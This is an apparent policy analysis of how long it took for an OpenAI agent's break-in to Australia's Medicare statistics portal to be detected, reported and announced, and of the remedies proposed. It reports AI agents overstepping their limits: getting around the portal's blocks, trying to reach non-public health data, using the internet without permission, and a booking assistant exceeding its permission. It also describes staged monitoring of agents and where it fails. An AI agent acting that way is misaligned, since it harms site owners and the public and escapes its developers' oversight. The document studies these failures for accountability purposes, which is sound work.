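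In August, OpenAI had the transcript, which recorded the task, the agent's reasoning and each action it took. Services Australia had the server but did not know there was anything to investigate. Once its staff knew about the flaw, they could confirm it themselves, but they could hardly have learned from the server that the visitor was an AI agent looking for figures on skin medicines.

Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI even for the length of the delay. Stone reports that OpenAI says it discovered the breach on 11 August, while the documents tabled in parliament give 12 August. The difference may well be due to time zones, because for most of 12 August in Canberra it was still 11 August in San Francisco. Both dates presumably come from the company, though, and no outsider has published evidence of when a reviewer first understood the transcript.

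The public also had trouble judging what the agent had done. On 24 September, according to Novaknown, OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI had admitted more in its email to Services Australia two weeks earlier, but Novaknown had only the published account, and concluded that the established record was "narrower than the rhetoric" of the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese.

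OpenAI may have shortened its account for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to publicize a flaw. But the government could correct the impression this left only because it had the email. If OpenAI had given Services Australia only the shorter version, the agency would have had to work out the rest from 12-week-old logs.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

The Medicare breach met OpenAI's criterion for disclosure, so the company did not use its discretion to leave the case out. Its judgement did affect how it described the case, since the email presented the break-in mainly as a flaw in the portal.

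The case of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare better illustrates the problem. Information Age reported that OpenAI at first judged its models' activity there to be below the threshold, although the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data. OpenAI could reasonably say that the agent had obtained no non-public data, but the institute's security staff might still have wanted to know about the attempt, if only to check that it had failed.

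Developers need some threshold for reporting, because websites routinely refuse harmless requests and reporting every refusal would make the serious cases hard to find. As Stone points out, even an unsuccessful intrusion can create work for a security team, and so can a notice about one. But when a developer sets the threshold privately, website owners never learn about the cases just below it, so they cannot object that the threshold is too high.

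Published rules have not settled which incidents developers should have to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the EU code of practice has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages "fits neither category cleanly". OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour.

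OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company manages severe risks, has a section on detecting, sorting, investigating and externally reporting "critical safety incidents". California's law uses the same term, but defines it narrowly enough to exclude a break-in that injured nobody. If OpenAI's staff were using that definition in August, they could have put the Medicare breach in a lower category without meaning to hide it.

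### Choosing when and whom to tell

This part of the argument fits the case best. A senior government figure told Stone that OpenAI's representatives "know our phone numbers; it's mad that they didn't use them". The company had contacts in Canberra. A commercial directory lists its Australian workforce at about 75, and since July it had retained Hanbury Strategy, which has four registered lobbyists. Emails released by the government show OpenAI's representatives coordinating announcements with ministers' offices and offering to talk by phone.

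Stone also says the meeting between Richard Marles and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took place before OpenAI notified the government. If so, Services Australia's slowness in passing on the news did not stop Marles from asking about the breach, because nobody in the government knew of it yet. Marles has said he does not know what Altman knew at the time.

Stone leaves open whether Altman kept bad news from a minister or had not heard it himself. Most arguments about self-reporting rest on the first possibility, that a developer decides to keep quiet out of self-interest. The second is no more reassuring to a government waiting to be told, because even an honest company cannot report what its senior people have not heard.

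OpenAI's discretion over timing also worked in the government's favour. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. The circumstances in which OpenAI may make a flaw public include credible evidence that someone is exploiting it, a recipient who does not respond, and a need to protect the public interest. Services Australia did not ask for details until 12 days after OpenAI's email. Whether or not the policy strictly covered a government website, OpenAI could have used similar reasoning to announce the breach first, as government staffers feared, but it left the announcement to Albanese.

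However, the policy leaves a good deal to the company's judgement. It allows exceptions when the parties disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it. An agency in that position cannot predict with much confidence when the public will hear about the flaw.

### The cost of telling

Disclosing the breach had consequences that OpenAI would have avoided, at least for a time, by keeping the transcript to itself. Fortune reported that Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". Information Age lists a government taskforce and a rapid review among the consequences, and says that the breach strengthened the government's case for its planned AI safety law. Kwon had to apologise to members of parliament and, as White reported, explain what the company was doing to control its agents.

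A developer's silence mostly harms other people. During the notification interval, the flaw stayed open and the portal's logs grew older, but neither problem harmed OpenAI. The response also cost money, and an organisation can face that expense even if it refuses to use AI agents. Stone asked how much staff time the response had taken, whether the government had needed outside help and what other work had to wait, but nobody could tell him. He argues that taxpayers may be paying part of the cost of someone else's research.

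As a rough illustration, suppose a company cares only about its own interests and expects exposure later to hurt it three times as much as reporting now. Reporting then makes sense only if the chance of exposure is more than one in three. For the Medicare portal alone, the chance must have looked much lower, since the agency had not raised an alarm in 12 weeks.

OpenAI reported the breach anyway. Its staff may have thought that the agency ought to know, a motive the calculation leaves out. But by September, exposure was also more likely than one would expect from the portal's logs. Outside researchers were looking for traces of OpenAI's agents, the company was preparing to notify many other organisations, and some of its employees had spoken to Reuters about the German wiki. The email went out within days of the wiki story. That timing fits either motive, so we can learn little from the case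 about whether a developer would report a breach that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

Employees matter to reporting because they can see records that outsiders cannot. Stone cites a New York Times report that some OpenAI employees warned months before the Hugging Face breach that tests were poorly monitored, and that the company ignored them. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had identified the weakness that later let the records of the Medicare run go unread.

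### What Australia would have learned without OpenAI

The best defence of OpenAI is that Australia might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. No published source identifies another way the news was reaching the government. Kwon had an interest in making this point, but it does look unlikely that the government would have found out by other means.

Services Australia's monitoring is not known to have raised an alarm. Transluce's findings about the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might eventually have led the government to question OpenAI, but *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the lab's work on 24 September, nearly two weeks after Services Australia read OpenAI's email. Officials would still have needed OpenAI to search its transcripts to learn of the Medicare portal breach.

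The facts could realistically have come out only through OpenAI's own search. An employee might have leaked the story, but only after the company had found the transcript. The law probably did not require OpenAI to search or to describe the break-in to the agency in writing, but it did both. A developer that had not searched would not have discovered the break-in, so it would not have had to apologise.

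Stone, a critic of OpenAI, writes that we "should want companies to find problems and disclose them", and that the company's new reporting framework and its pause in some work with its most capable models deserve some recognition. Cyber Daily reported that the head of the Australian Signals Directorate considered OpenAI's apology important.

This defence justifies OpenAI's search much better than its delay in reporting what it found. OpenAI deserves credit for finding the breach, but it had done so by 12 August, and the 29-day wait that followed did not help Services Australia. If only OpenAI could warn the agency, and its own agent had caused the problem, it had more reason to hurry than a stranger who happened to find the same flaw.

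### Does criticism discourage developers from searching?

Punishing companies for what they report may lead to fewer reports. A developer can avoid finding problems by searching less, keeping records for a shorter time or giving reviewers a narrower question. None of this requires lying, and it would be almost impossible to see from outside. A legal deadline that runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident adds to the temptation, because the company can't miss the deadline for an incident it never finds.

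There is no sign that the Australian reaction deterred OpenAI from searching further. After Albanese's criticism the company kept searching, and it later notified a sixth Australian government site. But OpenAI was then under intense scrutiny, and stopping would have looked very bad. Any deterrent effect would more likely show up at a smaller developer that had not yet started looking and was watching what happened to OpenAI.

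The effect of criticism on reporting also depends on what is being criticized. Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and the public inbox. A company that expects trouble for reporting late has a reason to report early, provided that early reporting earns it better treatment. The threat of prosecution, however, concerned the break-in itself and would have applied however quickly OpenAI had reported it. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude from such a threat that the company should write down as little as possible. By November, the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, which removed some of that pressure.

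In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability" and independent assessments, and does not argue that governments should rely on voluntary reporting. It says its investigations of the Hugging Face breach and other misbehaviour by its models show why the whole industry needs stronger standards. This position is partly self-interested, since a company that has already disclosed its incidents benefits when its competitors must disclose theirs. But the reasoning is sound. If only one developer searches for incidents and reports them, it looks careless compared with the others, and requiring all developers to do the same would remove much of that disadvantage.

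The paper also mentions insecure software and weak access controls, which have been problems for decades. The Medicare portal did have such a flaw, which anyone who found it could have exploited. Fixing these flaws would reduce the number of break-ins, but it would not help an agency learn about the ones that still happen.

### Why nobody can count the unreported cases

The incidents that developers have disclosed are not enough to judge self-reporting by. An incident becomes known only if someone finds it and then someone discloses it, and the number of known cases doesn't reveal how many were missed or withheld. If agents broke into 200 systems, and developers found half of the break-ins and disclosed a fifth of those, the public would hear about 20. The public would also hear about 20 if there were only 25 break-ins, and developers found nine-tenths of them and disclosed nine-tenths of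 what they found. Yet 180 break-ins would remain unknown to the public in the first case, and only about five in the second.

For the same reason, a rising number of reported cases does not necessarily mean that agents are behaving worse. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported a further disclosure two days after Albanese's announcement, about agents interacting with several American government sites in unexpected ways. Altman described the company's review as "extensive and ongoing". New cases were appearing in September largely because OpenAI was reviewing old runs. A developer that had not started a review would have had fewer cases to report, even though its agents might have been behaving worse.

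Outsiders could roughly estimate how many affected sites a developer has missed by comparing its list with one from an independent search. Suppose the developer lists 100 sites, and researchers working from public traces list 20, of which 16 are also on the developer's list. The developer has found 80 percent of the researchers' sites. If it found the same share of all affected sites, the total is about 125, and it missed about 25. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

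OpenAI hinted at such a comparison in its response to Transluce, saying that much of the activity the lab had found seemed to overlap with cases already under investigation. But "much" is too vague to calculate a total from, and the method works only if each side draws up its list without seeing the other's. The method also tends to underestimate the total, because both sides easily find the same conspicuous incidents. The number of quiet cases like the Medicare breach is the hardest to estimate, and those cases may matter most to the system's owner.

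Developers' reviews may miss some incidents entirely. The security newsletter Risky Bulletin argued in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* that the AI sector seems to lack the tools and understanding to monitor its models even in closed tests, and asked what other customers with private access to powerful models were doing with them. OpenAI's retrospective review covered its own training and evaluation runs. If a bank gives an agent a research task and the agent enters someone else's server, the bank may hold the only full record, and it has even less experience than OpenAI in looking for such incidents.

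## Which changes would shorten the delay next time?

Monitoring agents while they run would have saved the most time, up to 54 of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement. A law giving OpenAI 72 hours to tell Services Australia would have saved at least 26 days, and quicker handling inside the Australian government would have saved about a week. Since September, both OpenAI and the government have promised faster reporting, but faster reporting only helps once a developer has found something to report.

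### What OpenAI has changed

According to White, Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee on 6 October that OpenAI now reports data security incidents immediately and was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for cases where it finds its agents are capable of unauthorised actions.

The first change would shorten the notification interval. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on the day it recorded the incident internally, the agency would have heard 29 days sooner. But "immediately" does not specify when the company counts itself as aware of an incident, and OpenAI can drop an internal procedure as easily as it adopted one.

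It is less clear which interval the second change would shorten. If Kwon's description is taken literally, the system responds to what agents can do, before they have done any harm. OpenAI's staff had grounds to intervene in this way around 26 May, when they saw agents using the internet without permission, and doing so might have prevented the Medicare breach. Kwon may instead have meant that OpenAI will stop a run once it catches an agent misbehaving. That would shorten the detection interval if the company monitors routine research tasks as closely as hacking tests.

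OpenAI also promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A local team would give officials a contact at the company and could tell security staff in San Francisco which official to call. That could have shortened the notification interval somewhat, but only if the security staff had told the local team about the breach.

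### What the Australian government has done

The taskforce that Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September carried out a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released the same day, covered the government's conduct as well as OpenAI's. The reviewers were to consider who should report AI incidents, to whom and above what threshold, and how agencies should tell each other about an incident.

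The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it kept the findings private, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong. For example, the reviewers may have worked out why Services Australia took four days to tell the Prime Minister's office about a flaw it had already confirmed, but the public has not heard the reason.

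Some of the recommendations would help shorten the publication interval. EconoTimes lists AI training for agency staff, which might help an analyst recognise that an email about a flaw is really about a break-in. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans also have until the end of 2026 to report on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans. Other recommendations, such as making fewer government systems reachable from the internet, are meant to prevent break-ins. The Medicare portal would probably have stayed online anyway, because it exists to provide figures to the public.

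The government acted fastest on its old technology. In late September it ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). The Department of Home Affairs issued the order and gave agencies six months to list their "legacy" systems (iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*), so the lists should be ready around the end of March 2027. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reported that the government would also retire vulnerable systems sooner.

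The order is binding under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's security rules for its own agencies. The head of Home Affairs can issue a direction about a security risk, and the head of each agency must follow it. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists earlier directions, including bans on TikTok and on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products.

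A list of old systems does not itself shorten any of the three intervals. It could prevent a break-in if agencies repair what they find, or speed up detection if they add better monitoring. A similar exercise in July 2024 gives some reason for doubt. The Department of Home Affairs' *Direction 002-2024 Technology Asset Stocktake* (2024) covered all internet-facing systems and required agencies to manage the risks from vulnerable technology. The portal faced the internet, so the direction should have covered it, yet the portal had a serious flaw in June 2026.

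The plan for an AI law predates the disclosure of the breach. In his 15 July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) promised national standards for AI and said he aimed to bring legislation to parliament early the next year. He spoke mostly about data centres, jobs and copyright, and did not mention incident reporting. He said the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, since Australia might then miss out on investment.

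By November the government had expanded its plans and was considering six obligations for AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the Guardian. One is to notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly, and another is to keep security controls in place at every stage of development. The security obligation matters here because the Medicare agent was an internal model that the public never used. Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. When a reporter asked him whether the June breach would have broken the proposed law, he did not answer directly. On 1 December, Information Age still described the legislation as planned for 2027.

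### How much time each proposal would have saved

The table gives rough estimates for five proposals, each taken alone, with every other stage assumed to take as long as it did.

| Proposal | Interval it shortens | Days saved, out of 97 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents as they run | Detection | Up to 54 | The monitor flags the run and someone acts on it the same day |
| A 72-hour legal deadline | Notification | 26 to 37 | OpenAI meets the deadline |
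| Outside evaluators with access to records | Notification | 0 to 29 | They see the internal record and are free to warn the agency |
| A staffed government contact | Publication | About 7 | OpenAI uses it, and staff pass the news on at once |
| Agents that identify themselves | Detection | Probably 0 | Services Australia reacts to the blocked requests |

The top figures in the first two rows cannot both be right. If OpenAI learned of the breach as early as 1 August, a deadline would have saved 37 days, but monitoring would have saved 43, which is less than the top figure in its row.

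### A deadline counted from awareness

A reporting deadline is the proposal closest to becoming law, and OpenAI has said it would welcome a duty to report. The company and nine others have also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a November declaration that commits them to sharing alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, so a company could take 29 days to share an alert without breaking that commitment.

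A 72-hour deadline would produce more wrong or trivial reports than a 15-day one, and someone in government would have to read them. One solution is to require a brief first notice that names the system and describes what the agent seems to have done, followed by a full account. The first notice would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking for the flaw.

The law would also have to state who receives the notice. The obligation Bot Mutiny describes would require companies to notify the Australian government. That would have worked for the Medicare portal, because the government was also the victim. If an agent broke into a private hospital's server, officials would have to pass the warning on, which they did slowly in September. Requiring the developer to tell the system's owner and the regulator at the same time would be safer.

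Deadlines help only if organisations meet them, and Services Australia's record is not encouraging. iTnews reported that an internal audit in September 2023 found the agency was not finishing its data breach assessments within the legal limit of 30 days. The agency said the following month that it had dealt with the audit's recommendations, but federal auditors have not verified this.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines would make AI companies comply. He told the Guardian that the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. He may be too pessimistic about reporting, since a developer gains little from missing a deadline if it expects the incident to come out anyway. His argument is more persuasive for incidents that outsiders would probably never discover.

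The reviewers also suggested the gentler approach of protecting developers that report promptly. Australia already restricts how the government may use what companies volunteer about cyber incidents, and the reviewers proposed exploring something similar for AI incidents and near misses. Including near misses would help with cases like the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent tried and failed to get non-public data. Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted more facts, and did not mention fear of the law. If that is the whole explanation, legal protection would have saved little time in August.

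### A duty to monitor agents as they run

To shorten the detection interval, someone or something at OpenAI would have had to notice what the agent was doing in June.

Monitoring usually works in stages, because people cannot read everything. An automatic check that uses little computing power looks at each action, such as a command or a request to a website, and passes suspicious ones to a more capable AI model, which reads more of the run and decides whether to alert a person. The developer can also have the system pause the agent until someone has reviewed the run. Pausing the agent when it first tried to get around the portal's blocks might have prevented the breach.

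A monitor might not have caught this run, and staff might not have acted on its alert. In late June, they let a test continue after a security alert. On the generous assumption that a monitor had an 80 percent chance of flagging the Medicare run and staff had an 80 percent chance of acting on the alert, the chance of catching it in June would have been 64 percent.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a billion tasks and the monitor wrongly alerts a person to one in 10,000. Reviewing those 100,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take one full-time reviewer about nine years, so the developer would need a team. It would also have to pay for the computing, and pausing agents would slow down training. A large company can afford this, but a smaller developer could fairly object that a rule designed for OpenAI would take up a much larger share of its budget.

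The proposed obligation to maintain security controls throughout development comes close to a duty to monitor, though the government has not explicitly proposed one. The reviewers also suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm when the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A developer that never checked what its agents were doing would struggle to show that it had taken such steps. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should not be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

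A company could not avoid this offence by remaining ignorant of an incident, as it could with a reporting deadline. But the offence might also discourage a company that did find an incident from reporting it, since the report could become evidence against the company. The government would need to reconcile the offence with the protections for prompt reporting, for instance by treating a quick report as a sign that the company had behaved reasonably.

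A duty on developers would not cover every agent. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do. That is sensible advice for one person booking a gym class, but nobody could review each of the billions of runs that OpenAI had to search.

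Monitoring and a reporting deadline would work much better together than separately. If OpenAI had noticed the breach on 19 June and reported it within 72 hours, Services Australia would have known by 22 June. If the government had then taken the same 14 days as it did, Albanese could have told the public on 6 July, 17 days after the breach.

### A staffed government contact

A single contact for AI incidents, staffed around the clock, could have saved most of the week or so that the government lost in September. It might also have shortened the time before notification, because security engineers are more likely to call early if they have an obvious number to use. There is no good way to estimate that effect.

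Keeping one person on duty to answer a phone at all 168 hours of the week requires at least five staff working 38 hours each, and more to cover illness and leave. Services Australia already has a round-the-clock operation centre that could take urgent reports.

The contact should probably be an office outside any single agency, so that it can see the pattern when a developer writes to several governments, as OpenAI did in September. This would add a handover, because the office would have to find the right people at each agency. Agencies might also object to another body learning of their security problems before they have checked them.

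Some changes could be made without a new law. Home Affairs could issue another direction, requiring agencies to call the National Cyber Security Coordinator within a day of confirming that an AI agent has entered their systems. A February 2026 direction about a Cisco networking product set a precedent by requiring agencies to assess and report possible break-ins. In September, a one-day rule would have brought the coordinator in on the 16th instead of around the 19th, at almost no cost.

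### Agents that identify themselves

Programs that visit websites often include a label with each request, such as the name of a browser or search engine, but anyone can fake this label. Developers could identify their agents more reliably by signing each request with a secret digital key, so the website can check the signature and know which company is responsible.

The signature would have told Hugging Face and the German wiki's moderators whose agents they were dealing with. It would probably have saved no time at the Medicare portal, because nobody at Services Australia is known to have noticed the visit. In theory, software could have matched the signature to the blocked requests and sent OpenAI an automatic complaint that morning. That would have saved most of the first 83 days, but only if somebody at OpenAI had read the complaint.

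The signature would also have to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that works around a block might find that unsigned requests go through more easily. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents used other companies' browsing services, which might not have passed on a signature.

Websites could use signatures to shut out all agents, including useful ones, so researchers and AI companies would have grounds to object. The government also has a reason for caution. Albanese said in his July speech that he wanted official information such as disaster warnings to reach people who never visit the government's own sites, and AI systems are one way to reach them. A less technical alternative is to require visitors to log in, and the Signals Directorate advises online services to use suitable checks on their users. Requiring logins would give the portal's security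 staff something to compare a visit with, but it would also make public statistics harder to access.

### Outside access to developers' records

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in November that the law should place outside evaluators inside AI companies. This could shorten a similar delay if the evaluators read internal records, rather than only testing new models' abilities, and were free to report what they found. If an evaluator had read OpenAI's internal record on 12 August and alerted the Australian government that day, Services Australia would have heard 29 days earlier.

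Access to run records matters more for shortening the delay than access to models. The Australian government's list of possible obligations includes independent evaluation of models, which usually means giving a model tasks and measuring the results. Evaluators might find that a model tends to get around restrictions, but these tests would not tell them that an earlier run had entered a government server.

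Evaluators would also need permission to disclose what they find. Companies usually ask outsiders who see confidential material to agree to keep it secret, and an evaluator bound by such an agreement could do little except urge the company to disclose sooner. A law could make an exception for warning the owner of an affected system. Developers would have reasonable concerns about trade secrets, and about privacy if the records included users' conversations as well as training runs.

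A narrower option is to give the affected organisation a legal right to the records of what an agent did on its system. This is easier to defend because the organisation would see only the runs that concern it. But it would not have made the government faster in September, because Services Australia was slow to ask for the evidence OpenAI had already offered.
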